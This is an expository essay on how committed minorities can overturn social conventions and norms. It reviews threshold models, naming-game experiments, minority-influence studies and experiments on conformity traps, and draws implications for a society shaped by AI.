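# Committed minorities and moral change: tipping points, norm cascades and what they imply for a society transformed by AI

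## Norms, thresholds and committed minorities

A committed minority is a group smaller than half of a population whose members always act on their position and cannot be persuaded or pressured to abandon it. Sociologists, physicists and legal scholars study such groups because they have sometimes changed what a whole society accepts. Campaigners against British slavery and campaigners for women's votes began as small groups and eventually changed the law. So did American campaigners against alcohol, although the country repealed Prohibition in 1933.

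The question is whether a society can count on a few people with better values to bring the rest along. It applies to the past and to a future that artificial intelligence (AI) may transform, in which people with good values may again be few. But "bringing the rest along" can mean several things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

### Conventions, norms and convictions

A convention is a pattern that people follow only because they benefit from doing what others do, whichever option they have settled on. For example, people on a crowded pavement keep to one side, and it hardly matters which side as long as others do the same. Ye and Zino (2024), in *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms*, add the example of choosing between a handshake and a bow, where the only real mistake is for two people to make different gestures.

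A social norm is a pattern of behaviour that people prefer to follow when they expect most others to follow it and to think that everyone ought to. A dinner guest who goes out to the balcony to smoke is following one. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* (Andrighetto and Vriens, 2022) follows the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri in distinguishing two kinds of belief that sustain norms. "Empirical expectations" are beliefs about what others do, and "normative expectations" are beliefs about what others think one ought to do and may punish one for not doing. Empirical expectations are enough to sustain a convention. When following a norm goes against people's own interest, they need both, because people who see others break the rule and get away with it have little reason to keep it.

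A moral conviction, such as a refusal ever to hurt an innocent person, hardly depends on what other people do.

The difference matters because a change in expectations is enough to end a convention, but may not be enough to change a conviction. Ye and Zino recount how Spanish writers spelled their word for "only" as "solo" at the start of the nineteenth century, switched to "sólo" towards its end, and returned to "solo" in the 2010s. These changes did not require anyone to change their mind about anything important. Andrighetto and Vriens argue that it is much easier to shift what people expect of one another than what they personally believe to be right. This helps campaigners, but it also makes the gains of earlier campaigners easier to undo.

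The same practice can be a social norm for most people and a conviction for a few, and committed minorities usually act in such mixed settings. But most of the mathematical work deals with plain conventions. Andrighetto and Vriens complain that researchers who model sudden social change seldom measure why people switched. Applying a result about which name players choose in a game to slavery therefore requires much more argument.

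### Granovetter's crowd

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), explains how individual dispositions add up to mass behaviour. It considers choices between two options where what each person gains or loses depends on how many others have chosen each one. His main example is a riot, since the chance of arrest falls as the riot grows, but he meant the model to cover strikes, voting, the adoption of birth control in Korean villages and leaving a boring lecture.

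Each person in the model has a threshold, which is the share of others who must already have changed before that person does. At that point, the benefits of joining in start to seem greater than the drawbacks. Two people can have the same threshold for different reasons.

Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0, the instigator, breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

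Replacing the person with threshold 1 with another person with threshold 2 raises the crowd's average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51, but it stops the riot from spreading. The instigator still breaks the window, but everyone else sees one rioter and needs to see at least two, so nobody joins in.

In Granovetter's general rule, r(t) is the share of the crowd that has joined by time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or less. Then r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], and the process stops when F(r) = r. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, state the condition for a complete cascade. At every level of participation short of the whole group, the number of people whose thresholds are met must exceed the number already participating. The altered crowd fails this condition at the first step, because the instigator, who is already acting, is the only person with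 a threshold of 1 or less.

So two groups with almost the same attitudes can behave in opposite ways, which makes outcomes a poor guide to attitudes. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing a mob of radicals in one square, and in the other a lone madman with respectable citizens looking on. Inferring attitudes from outcomes can mislead even more than this. Macy and Evtushenko describe a group in which every member has a threshold of 1. They are all far more eager to act than the average person in Granovetter's first crowd, but nothing happens because nobody will go first.

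Granovetter also tested whether this result depends on evenly spaced thresholds. He gave 100 people thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied only the standard deviation. As the standard deviation grew, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation reached about 12.2. He admitted that he knew of no sociological reason why so slight a change should matter so much.

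He also considered crowds that form by chance, such as 100 people gathering at random in a city whose population has the even ladder of thresholds. The chance that the crowd contains no instigator is 37 per cent. The chance that it contains exactly one instigator and nobody with a threshold of 1 is a further 14 per cent. In just over half of all gatherings, then, at most one person riots, even though everyone in a perfectly representative crowd would. An observer would look for a cause when one evening was quiet and another violent, but in this model the only difference is who happened to turn up.

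Macy and Evtushenko offer a serious reply to this picture of fragility. In Granovetter's model, people follow their thresholds rigidly, so someone with a threshold of 2 will never join a lone rioter. Macy and Evtushenko gave each person a small chance of acting too early or hanging back, with an average error rate of about 3 per cent in one version. Most of the unpredictability disappeared, because sooner or later someone acted before their threshold was met and the cascade continued. Even groups with too few instigators sometimes started by accident, and the effects were stronger in larger groups. If real people are a little erratic, which seems likely, a big society may depend less on one particular person than Granovetter's example suggests. Macy and Evtushenko still accept his main point, that a cascade can stall at a level that does not match what people want.

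### People who do not revert

Unlike a committed person, who never reverts, a person with a low threshold joins easily but only conditionally. Someone who joined because two others had joined loses that reason when those two leave, and Granovetter noted that departures can prompt further departures in a reverse bandwagon. Even an instigator weighs costs and benefits, and a harsher punishment could change the decision.

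Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, built a model around this difference. Each simulated person holds opinion A, opinion B or both. At every step, a random speaker voices one opinion to a random listener. If the listener already holds it, both drop any other opinion; if not, the listener adds it. An ordinary holder of B who hears A once comes to hold both, and switches to A if they hear it again before hearing B. At the start, everyone holds B except a committed share of the population, who hold A and never change.

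Because the committed never change their minds, opinion A eventually wins in any finite population. When they make up less than about 10 per cent of the population, the time this takes grows exponentially with population size. Doubling the population roughly squares the time, so in a large society A would in practice never win. Above 10 per cent, doubling the population adds only a small fixed amount of time. The share of people holding only B drops abruptly at this boundary, from about 65 per cent just below it to zero just above it.

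That boundary is the critical mass, the smallest committed minority that converts the rest of the population. Writers often confuse it with the tipping point, which is the level of adoption beyond which change sustains itself. The tipping point can be several times larger because it includes everyone who has adopted the new behaviour, converts included, while the critical mass includes only people who will not give way.

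A small calculation shows the difference between a tipping point and a critical mass. In *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping*, Wiedermann, Smith and colleagues (2020) divide a population into A committed people who always act, C people who act if enough others do, and a remainder who never act. The number acting then follows R(t + 1) = A + C × F(R(t)), where F is the share of conditional people whose thresholds have been met. In an invented crowd of 100, nobody is in the group that never acts, and the conditional people's thresholds follow Granovetter's bell curve, with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 10. With no committed people, participation settles at about one person. The tipping point lies between 14 and 15, so if 15 people acted at once, nearly all the others would follow. With three committed people, participation stalls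 at about five. With four, it grows slowly at first and then almost everyone joins, so the critical mass is four.

Wiedermann and colleagues consider individual thresholds difficult and perhaps impossible to measure directly. They also point out that Granovetter's original model, with the threshold distributions researchers usually assume, tends to end with either nobody or everybody acting. If the model includes some people who will never join, a successful cascade stops short of the whole population, which is closer to what happens in real societies.

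Estimates of the critical mass differ widely as a result, and there is no universal percentage to aim for. Andrighetto and Vriens list theoretical values of 40, 10 and 3 per cent, and the best-known laboratory experiment put it at about 25 per cent. Differences in how people behave and whom they interact with explain some of the spread. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015) reports that a much smaller minority is enough if its members also speak up more often than others, and that a polarized network, in which people mostly talk to those who agree with them, works against the minority. In *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*, Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2021) let people meet in groups instead of pairs. They found that the necessary minority can be very small when ordinary people are slow to change their views,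 and that group size matters in complicated ways.

### Norm entrepreneurs and cascades

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the idea of the norm entrepreneur, a person or group that deliberately works to make others adopt a new norm rather than only living by it. Sunstein (1996), in *Social Norms and Social Roles*, starts from the observation that people often obey norms to which they feel little allegiance. Many would like the norm gone, but whoever defies it first suffers for it, while everyone else shares the benefit. Norm entrepreneurs can overcome this problem by showing their own commitment, building coalitions and making defiance less risky for the next person. As the risk falls, more people speak up, until the defenders of the old norm face disapproval instead. The result is a norm cascade, the rapid spread of a norm once adoption has passed a tipping point. Political scientists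 later applied the idea to norms that spread from state to state.

Sunstein's examples include the end of apartheid in South Africa and the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. On his account, hostility to both regimes was already widespread and intense, but people hid it, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. The examples therefore give weaker support than they first appear to for the hope that a virtuous few can change a society's values. A norm entrepreneur who reveals a hidden majority has done something valuable, but has not persuaded an unwilling majority to adopt better values.

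### Behaviour, belief and law

A minority may change how people behave in public, what they privately believe, or what the law requires, and success in one does not guarantee success in the others. Sunstein imagines a Californian who considers himself an environmentalist and favours a law making recycling compulsory, but does not recycle.

Cascades change behaviour first. Andrighetto and Vriens describe the early movers as acting on their own beliefs about right and wrong, while the large majority who join after the tipping point do so because their expectations of others have changed. *The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) simulates an extreme case, in which a few fanatics support a norm and the vast majority oppose it. If each person sees only their immediate neighbours, the norm can still spread, with people complying with it and even enforcing it on one another, but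 it does not spread when everyone can see everyone. Everyone can therefore comply with a norm that nearly everyone privately rejects. Sunstein thought that compliance may eventually turn into private belief, but this further step may take a long time.

Law sometimes records what people have already accepted and sometimes changes what they accept. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) cites the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments in some cases changed the rules on social distancing before communities changed their habits, and a natural experiment in which legalization shifted people's attitudes. Carbonara, Parisi and von Wangenheim, in *Lawmakers as Norm Entrepreneurs*, argue that legislation can create a norm where none existed, but warn that legal intervention can also have undesirable effects. People's response also depends greatly on who is speaking.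 Sunstein suggests that when Nancy Reagan told American teenagers to "just say no" to drugs, many may have felt more inclined to use them.

### What would count as reliable

Reliable steering means that the minority with better values would win in most comparable situations, and that its win would last. One famous victory doesn't establish either. Some riots in Granovetter's city are enormous, and someone who had read only about those would badly overestimate the size of the next one. To judge how often committed minorities win, we also need to know about the ones that lost. These are harder to find, particularly since, as Andrighetto and Vriens observe, people usually recognize social tipping only in hindsight. A win also may not last. Ye and Zino treat every new convention as the next status quo, which holds for a period and then probably gives way in turn.

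Nothing in these models represents one opinion as better than another. Xie and colleagues gave their two opinions identical rules, so swapping the labels would not change the result. In their model, a committed minority of twelve per cent would be as successful in spreading cruelty as in spreading kindness. If good values do have an advantage in the real world, it must come from something the models leave out, such as the arguments people can give for them or the resistance of those who suffer under the alternative.

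## The naming experiments: overturning a convention with a quarter of the group

In a simulation, a committed minority can win because the modeller wrote rules that allow it. History can't settle whether real people behave that way, because nobody can rerun a campaign with fewer campaigners. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested this directly by letting groups of strangers establish a small convention and then introducing people who tried to overturn it.

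### Ten groups and a photograph

The researchers recruited 194 people online and randomly assigned them to ten online groups of 20 to 30. Everyone in a group saw the same photograph of a face. In each encounter, the software paired two members, who typed a name for the face at the same time. Each gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they differed, although nobody's total could fall below zero. The players then saw what their partner had typed and moved on to someone new. They didn't know how large the group was or whom they were facing, and they earned nothing extra if the whole group agreed.

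Even so, every group soon settled on a single name. The researchers treated a name as established once no more than two players were using a different one. Confederates working for the researchers then all began typing the same new name and kept typing it until the game ended. The researchers picked names such as "Mary" that had often become established in earlier runs of the game, so that the new name would be no stranger than the one it was meant to replace.

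The ten groups formed five pairs, with both groups in a pair the same size. In each pair, confederates made up less than 25 per cent of one group and at least 25 per cent of the other. In one pair, the two minorities differed by a single person. The old name survived in all five groups with the smaller minorities. Some players tried the new name but went back to the old one, and in the last round an average of 6 per cent of the ordinary players were using the new name. In all five groups with the larger minorities, most ordinary players switched. Where confederates made up 25 to 27 per cent, between 72 and 100 per cent of the others had switched by the end, and at 31 per cent everyone had.

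The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent of its group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25 per cent. Nobody tested anything in between, partly because the groups were small. In a group of 20, four confederates are 20 per cent and five are 25. The trials therefore show only that the critical mass in this game lies between 21 and 25 per cent, and the more exact figures that people quote come from a model.

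Five wins in five trials is also little evidence that a minority of this size wins reliably. The difference between the two sets of groups is unlikely to be luck (the researchers give a probability of 0.01), but a minority that won only 55 per cent of the time would still win five in a row about once in every twenty attempts. The confederates were also still taking part when each game ended, so we can't tell from these trials whether the new name would have lasted without them.

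### Where 24 per cent comes from

The researchers predicted a threshold of about 25 per cent using a simple model of how players choose names. In the model, each person remembers the last M names they heard and uses the most common one. Earlier runs of the game suggested that M was about 12, and with a memory of roughly that length the model correctly predicted about 80 per cent of players' choices. Committed people ignore their memories and always use the new name. When Centola and colleagues simulated a population of 1,000 for a long time, the new name failed with a committed share of 24.1 per cent and took over completely at 24.2 per cent.

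A short calculation gives the same threshold without any simulation. It does not appear in the 2018 paper, though Wyse and Foxall (2024), in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions*, solved the model by the same route. Let C be the committed share of the population and x the share of everyone else who has switched. The chance that the next name a person hears is the new one is then

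q = C + (1 − C)x

In a large population that mixes freely, the 12 names in someone's memory are like 12 tosses of a coin that lands on "new" with probability q. A person who has heard the new name more than six times uses it, and a person who has heard each name six times picks one at random. Wyse and Foxall proved that splitting ties evenly in this way makes a memory of 12 behave exactly like a memory of 11, in which ties can't happen. The population is therefore at rest when

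x = P(Binomial(11, q) ≥ 6)

The right-hand side is the chance that at least six of 11 tosses land on "new". The population stops changing when this chance equals the share of people who have switched.

Suppose 20 per cent of the group are committed and nobody else has switched. The others then hear the new name in a fifth of their encounters, and by chance about 1.2 per cent of them have heard it in most of their recent ones. When those people switch, everyone hears the new name slightly more often, so the share who have switched rises to 1.5 per cent and settles near 1.6. It settles near 3 per cent if 22 per cent are committed, and near 7 if 24 per cent are. Once about 24.2 per cent are committed, the share stops settling at a low level, which by then has reached roughly a tenth. With 25 per cent committed, the share rises over successive rounds to 3.4, 5.4, 6.8, 7.9 and 8.9 per cent. The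 increases stay small for a while and then grow until everyone has switched.

That slow start helps to explain why some of the successful groups had not fully converted when their games ended. The average game lasted about 45 rounds, and in the simulations, minorities of 25 to 30 per cent did not reliably convert the whole group in that time.

The equation also shows why so few people are enough. When a quarter of the group uses the new name, a player who sticks to the old one matches three partners in four and earns an average of 5 cents per encounter, while a player who switches loses an average of 5 cents. The old name remains the better choice until half of all encounters feature the new one, so a player who knew how common each name was would keep using the old one. But players judge from only a dozen encounters, and a few of them, by chance, meet the new name in most of those and switch.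 Each switch makes the new name more common, which makes other players more likely to switch too. In this model, if people could see which name the whole population was using, as voters can see opinion in a reliable poll, the committed group would have to be about half the population.

### How the number moves

Centola and colleagues warn that 25 per cent is not a universal value for changing social conventions. In their own model, the critical mass depends heavily on how much people remember and on whether they prefer one name to another.

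| Ordinary people's memory and preference | Committed share needed | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Last 1 or 2 names, no preference | Any share above zero | Wyse and Foxall |
| Last 3 or 4 names, no preference | 11 per cent | Calculated from the equation above |
| Last 12 names, no preference | 24.2 per cent | Centola and colleagues, and the equation above |
| Last 25 names, no preference | 31 per cent | Wyse and Foxall |
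| Last 100 names, no preference | About 40 per cent | Centola and colleagues |
| Last 12 names, new name worth twice as much | Just under 10 per cent | Centola and colleagues, and the equation adapted |
| Last 12 names, old name preferred only in a tie | 29 per cent | Calculated from the equation adapted |
| Last 12 names, old name worth twice as much | About 43 per cent | Calculated from the equation adapted |
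| Last 12 names, old name worth three times as much | More than half | Calculated from the equation adapted |

Someone who remembers only one name repeats whatever they heard last. Ordinary people then convert one another in both directions at equal rates, so the committed, who push only one way, always win in the end. Longer memories give people a better sample of the names in use, which makes a minority name less likely to dominate someone's memory by chance. Wyse and Foxall show that the critical mass approaches 50 per cent as memory grows without limit.

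To add preferences, Centola and colleagues multiply the reward for matching on a name by the share of remembered encounters in which that name appeared. If a match on name A is worth 1 and A fills 60 per cent of someone's memory, A's expected value is 0.6. If a match on B is worth 2 and B fills the other 40 per cent, B's is 0.8, and the person uses B although it is rarer. (The supplement to the paper attaches these two values to the wrong letters.)

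People can also prefer the old name, and this matters more for moral change, because established practices usually suit somebody. The authors write that when people prefer the existing convention, the minority needs to be only marginally larger. That follows from the equation if the preference is weak. But if people value the old name twice as much as the new one, the committed share has to rise from 24 to about 43 per cent, and if they value it three times as much, no minority is large enough. It's easy to think of practices whose beneficiaries valued them more than three times as highly as the alternative.

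The critical mass also depends on the rule by which people change their minds. In Xie and colleagues' model, past encounters count for little, since hearing the new opinion twice in a row converts a person, and the model's formula gives a critical mass of about 9.8 per cent. When Wyse and Foxall gave simulated people a memory of two names, a committed group of any size won. When they changed only what undecided people do, so that anyone with one memory of each name switches completely to whichever they hear next, the committed group needed to be about 7 per cent of the population.

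The 10 per cent figure reached the public with few of these qualifications. In *Minority Rules* (2011), a press release from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, one of the researchers says that above 10 per cent an idea "spreads like flame", and compares the process to the fall of dictators in Tunisia and Egypt. In the paper, however, Xie and colleagues recommend their model for situations in which people lose little by changing their opinion, or change it without deliberating. Neither describes a person deciding whether to join a crowd in front of armed police. The naming experiments don't support 10 per cent either, since all five minorities that failed were larger than 15 per cent.

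In some later models, a far smaller minority can overturn a convention. Iacopini and colleagues simulated the naming game on records of who met whom in a French high school with 327 people. When people were moderately reluctant to settle on one name, a single committed person converted everyone in about 95 per cent of the runs. In their model, a group that could agree on a name does so only some of the time. Otherwise its members keep the names they already know and add the one they have just heard. Someone who has learned the new name from the committed person can therefore keep it after meeting a user of the old one, so the new name survives long enough to spread. The committed person made no headway when people always settled on one name, and the two names coexisted indefinitely when people almost never did.

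Reluctance in this sense applies equally to both names, unlike attachment to the old ways. It helps the minority because people are slow to forget the new name. The preference figures in the table suggest that a population would be much harder for a minority to convert if it were slow to give up the old name but quick to forget the new one.

When the committed minority was small, the new name did better in very small and very large meetings than in medium-sized ones. Larger meetings are less likely to agree unanimously on an unfamiliar name, but each agreement converts more people at once.

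The size of the minority needed also depends on whether its members can move around. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) placed simulated people on a network in which each copied the local majority. A committed minority that stayed put had to make up roughly 25 per cent of the population, but about a tenth of that was enough if its members could occasionally swap places with a neighbour. Given enough time, the whole population then usually converted. The time allowed was one of the strongest influences on the threshold, so a small minority that would eventually win may take too long for the result to matter to anyone. The paper also notes that populations of language models playing the naming game tip too.

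A minority's influence could depend as much on the state of the surrounding society as on the minority's size. *Role of Committed Minorities in Times of Crisis* (2012) simulated a network in which a committed minority had negligible influence while consensus was firm, but could force the network to adopt its view in a crisis, when opinion was already liable to change abruptly. If real societies behave like this, we can predict little from a movement's size without also knowing whether it is acting during a crisis.

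### When the defenders are committed too

In all of these simulations, as in the naming experiments, only one side refuses to give way. The players who defended the old name did so because it was convenient, and none was committed to it on principle. Opponents of a moral campaign are usually less willing to give way.

Xie, Emenheiser and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of opinions on social networks*, used the same rule that had produced the 10 per cent figure, but gave each of two opinions its own committed supporters. Neither committed group ever converts, so complete agreement is impossible and each side can win at most a majority. The outcome depends on the sizes of both groups. When 12 per cent of the population are committed to the new opinion and face no committed opposition, they convert everyone quickly. They make almost no headway if another 12 per cent are committed to the old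 opinion, and the time before a chance fluctuation gives them the majority grows exponentially with population size.

For two committed groups of equal size, this deadlock holds until each reaches 16.23 per cent. Beyond that point the old majority dissolves and the uncommitted divide about evenly, so neither opinion dominates. To win against committed opponents, a minority must reach a critical size and also outnumber them.

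*Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities* (2015) covers the case in which there are more than two opinions and each has its own committed supporters. It finds that one opinion eventually suppresses the rest when these supporters are few, but that there is a stalemate when they are many. Its calculations also suggest that a society can be unstable when its uncommitted members are scattered among many opinions, so that a small committed group is enough to tip it. A reform movement that splits into rival factions could therefore lose to an establishment that none of the factions likes.

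These findings weaken the idea that a society can rely on a committed few to improve its values. Commitment is an advantage only when the other side lacks it, and people can be as stubborn about a bad practice as about a good one. None of the ten trials tested rival committed groups, so it is uncertain how closely people's behavior would match these models.

### What a name leaves out

People who switch to calling a face "Mary" give up nothing they believe in. Nobody's income or standing depended on the established name. Players lost only a few cents to mismatches during the change, and once everyone had switched, they earned exactly what they had before. Every name in the game is as good as any other, whereas in some later experiments players' preferences change, so that most come to want something other than the established option.

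Holding out was also easier for the confederates than it would be for real dissenters, because they were following instructions. A real dissenter in a minority of one quarter would lose money in three encounters out of four, and might reasonably give up. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering*, object that experiments of this kind exaggerate the power of minorities by ordering some participants never to waver. The experiment still tests what unwavering people can do, but it doesn't show how often a quarter of a population would hold out at a loss to themselves.

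Like the simulations, the game gives good causes no advantage. Centola and colleagues suggest that their findings may apply to civility on Facebook and bullying in teenagers' chat groups, and also to governments that plant people online. A government can create a committed minority by paying commenters. Centola and colleagues cite research on the Chinese government's use of anonymous commenters to steer conversations on Weibo, a social media platform, towards national pride and away from grievances.

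The result is strong evidence that a determined quarter of a group can overturn an arrangement that looks completely secure when people mainly want to match one another. Some morally important practices depend heavily on this wish to match others. Parents, for example, may follow a custom they dislike because other parents follow it. But the result gives no reason to expect that a quarter of a population could talk the rest out of something they believe or profit from. Shymanski and colleagues state this limit for their own model, which doesn't include values, punishments or beliefs about what anyone ought to do.

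### Changing what people believe

Psychologists had been putting determined minorities into small groups for decades to study whether they could change what others privately believed. The best-known experiment is *Influence of a Consistent Minority on the Responses of a Majority in a Color Perception Task*, by Serge Moscovici, Elisabeth Lage and Martine Naffrechoux (1969). They seated four ordinary participants with two confederates and showed them 36 blue slides of varying brightness. Everyone named the colour aloud. When the confederates called every slide green, the ordinary participants said "green" in 8.4 per cent of their answers, and about a third of them said it at least once. When the confederates said "green" for only two-thirds of the slides, the figure was 1.25 per cent, not much above the rate with no confederates present.

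Two people in six are a third of the group, a larger share than the confederates had in any of the ten naming groups, yet more than nine answers in ten stayed blue. Unlike players in the naming game, these participants were not paid to match one another, and they could judge the color for themselves by looking at the slide. Consistency clearly helped the minority, but it produced nothing like a cascade.

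A further test suggested that the minority had influenced participants more than their spoken answers showed. Participants privately sorted shades running from blue to green, and those who had sat with the consistent minority were more likely to call the intermediate shades green. This was true even of people who had never said "green" aloud. Moscovici later argued that minorities change people's private views by making them think about the question, while majorities tend to win public compliance.

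Wendy Wood and colleagues (1994) pooled the experiments on the subject in *Minority Influence*, and their results partly agree with him. Minorities had their clearest effects when people answered in private, on questions only indirectly related to the one the minority had raised. They had less influence on what people said publicly and on private answers to the question itself. This is almost the reverse of the naming game, in which public behaviour changed completely and there was no private belief to change. Such an effect might make later change easier, but it wouldn't look like a victory, and a campaigner would have trouble detecting it.

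The boldest evidence that minorities change people inwardly has not held up well. In 1980 Moscovici and Bernard Personnaz reported that people who heard a minority call blue slides green then saw a different afterimage, the colour that lingers after one looks away, as though the minority had altered their perception. Doms and Van Avermaet repeated the procedure that year and found a similar shift when a majority gave the "green" answers. Sorrentino, King and Leo found no general difference between the two, although participants who were suspicious of the experiment did shift, perhaps because they were looking harder at the slides. There is better evidence that a consistent minority changes people's stated answers than that it changes what they see.

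Later writers sometimes conflate the two kinds of evidence. *Tipping to Climate Action* (2025), a simulation study, cites both Moscovici's work on opinion and models of convention tipping as evidence of what committed minorities can do. Changing opinions and changing conventions are different outcomes, so the numbers from one set of findings don't apply to the other.

Wu and colleagues studied something closer to ordinary political disagreement. They asked 456 students at a university in northeastern China about three current questions: why people buy Huawei products, what caused the trade war between the United States and China, and who bears primary responsibility for the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The students answered on a scale from 1 to 99 in networks of about 28 people, saw the answers of five others, and could revise their own three times. In each network, the researchers identified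 the seven like-minded people whose opinions were furthest from the mainstream. These seven made up about a quarter of the network, but nobody told them to stick to their answers.

They generally didn't. Both sides moved towards each other, and the minority usually moved further. A quarter of the group was enough in the naming game because its members never switched names. Here, people were giving their own opinions and were free to revise them, and the majority's influence was stronger. Participants could also see each other's answers, so some of the movement may have been politeness.

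The researchers could strengthen the minority without telling anyone to hold out. When they quietly showed dissenters more of one another's answers, the dissenters gave in more slowly and the majority moved closer to their view. When they showed each person in the network mostly opinions like their own, the dissenters stayed even more united but had less influence on everyone else.

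## Experiments with norms that most people would rather drop

Nobody in the naming game had a reason to want the old name gone, but many harmful norms are kept up by people who would prefer something else. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, tested whether such norms collapse without help from a committed minority. They studied 1,020 students at the University of California, San Diego, divided into 54 small societies under nine sets of conditions.

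They planted no minority in any of them. Every participant chose freely and played for their own money, so the experiment tests whether instigators emerge by themselves and whether the rest follow. It can't show how many committed people would have been enough to change the norm.

### The price of going first

Each society had 20 members, or 10 in one condition, and played 31 rounds. In each round the software paired members at random, and each member chose blue or green. At the start everyone earned more from blue, and all 54 societies settled on it. In every later round, each person who still preferred blue had a one-in-ten chance of coming to prefer green for the rest of the game. On average, a slight majority preferred green by round 8, and 96 per cent did by the last round. Participants knew this rate of change from the beginning, so they had no reason to think most others still liked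 blue.

An earlier draft, *Social Change and the Conformity Trap* (2017), gives the payoffs. In the baseline condition, a person received 30 points for choosing their preferred colour and 20 for choosing the other. If two partners chose different colours, each lost 4 points for every member of the society whose choice differed from their own. If one person chose green and the 19 others chose blue, the person who chose green lost 76 points and their partner lost 4.

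These rules determine when green becomes the better choice for someone who prefers it. Let b be the extra reward for one's preferred colour (10 points in the baseline), p the largest possible penalty (76 points), and x the share of others choosing green. A person who chooses green meets a blue partner with probability 1 − x and then loses p(1 − x), so the expected loss is p(1 − x)². The expected loss from choosing blue is px². Green is at least as good once

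b ≥ p(1 − x)² − px²

which simplifies to

x ≥ 0.5 − 0.5b/p

Andreoni and colleagues call this share the society's tipping threshold, and it is a tipping point in the sense used so far. In the baseline it is 0.5 − 0.5 × 10/76, or 43 per cent. In another condition they raised the reward for preferring and choosing green to 50 points, raising b to 30 and lowering the threshold to 30 per cent. In a third they cut the penalty to 1 point per person, which lowered p to 19 and the threshold to just under 24 per cent, although they label it 23. These tipping points are not comparable with the 25 per cent from the naming experiments, which is a critical mass.

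Some people will move before the tipping threshold if they believe that their example will bring others along. The model represents this belief by γ (gamma), the number of rounds by which a person expects their own deviation to speed up change. Each round gained is worth another b, so a person's own threshold is

0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ)b/p

In the baseline, a person with a γ of 0 waits until 43 per cent of the others have switched, and a person with a γ of 3 waits until 24 per cent have. A person needs a γ of at least 6.6 to go first, because a lone green player finishes the round with −46 points instead of 20, and earning back those 66 points takes 6.6 rounds of the better norm at 10 points a round. A γ of about 1.5 is enough to go first when the reward is higher, and 0.9 when the penalty is lower.

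For their main prediction, the authors assumed that γ follows a bell curve with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Almost nobody in the baseline would then go first. Among people who preferred green, about 30 per cent would go first in the condition with the higher reward, and more than half in the condition with the lower penalty. The model predicted that societies would switch if the tipping threshold was below about 35 per cent, and that the chance of switching would fall quickly to zero above that level.

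### Which societies switched

| Condition | Tipping threshold | Societies that switched, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43 per cent | 0 |
| Higher reward for green | 30 per cent | 6 |
| Lower penalty | 23 per cent | 5 |
| Participants set the penalties | 40 per cent on average | 1 |
| Poll of preferences | 43 per cent | 5 |
| Public information about preferences | 43 per cent | 4 |
| Society of 10 | 43 per cent | 3 |
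| Faster feedback on others' choices | 43 per cent | 1 |
| Reward for instigators | 43 per cent | 3 |

All six baseline societies were still playing blue at the end, even though almost everyone preferred green by then and knew that the others did too. In each society, several people had tried green, up to three at once, but failed to change the norm.

The model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 societies in the first four rows, the reported success rate of 96 per cent. That is impressive for such a simple model, but those rows cover fewer than half of the societies. The researchers also set no threshold between 30 and 43 per cent, so the 35 per cent cut-off comes more from the model than from the data. The model also did not predict when a society would switch. The six societies with the higher reward had the same rules but reached their tipping thresholds anywhere from round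 7 to round 20.

In the other five conditions, the threshold stayed at 43 per cent and 16 of the 30 societies switched. The model predicts no change at that threshold unless people's expectations shift. Andreoni and colleagues attribute the switches to higher values of γ, but they inferred those values from the behaviour they were trying to explain. More reassuringly, when they fitted the model to half of the conditions, it predicted the others accurately. It also matched the outcome for every group in the naming experiments.

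### Punishing a change one wants

The most discouraging result comes from the societies whose members set the penalties themselves. In each round, participants chose whether their partner would lose 1, 4 or 7 points for each person on the other side if the two of them mismatched. If everyone had chosen 1, the threshold would have been the one at which five out of six other societies switched. But the average penalty rose over time, and five of these six societies stayed with blue.

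People who wanted the change also punished those who attempted it. Among people still choosing blue, those who preferred green set an average penalty of 3.12 points and those who preferred blue set 2.74, a difference that could be due to chance. In a VoxEU article, the authors explain that people who wanted the change did this because a transition is costly while it lasts. People were especially likely to raise the penalty after losing heavily in a mismatch.

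The Emperor's Dilemma simulation had shown that people could, in principle, enforce a norm they privately reject. Here real people did so, without fanatics to frighten them or false beliefs about what others wanted. Each had good reason to avoid a costly mismatch in the next round, but their combined choices kept the group from reaching the better norm.

### Showing people what others want

A poll did more for change than anything else that left the payoffs alone. In round 14, when about three-quarters of members could be expected to prefer green, participants said which colour they would like the group to choose from then on. They saw the totals and then played the round. Five of six societies switched. In another condition, the instructions described how preferences had actually developed in other societies, and four of six switched. (The VoxEU article gives ten for the two conditions together,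 where the working paper has nine.)

The poll probably helped by giving people a moment to switch to green together. Someone who has just seen fifteen others ask for green, and knows that they have all seen the same result, has good reason to expect them to choose it. The poll can't have worked mainly by correcting mistaken beliefs about preferences, since everyone already knew roughly how many people preferred green. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the totals from that of the timing, because the poll provided both.

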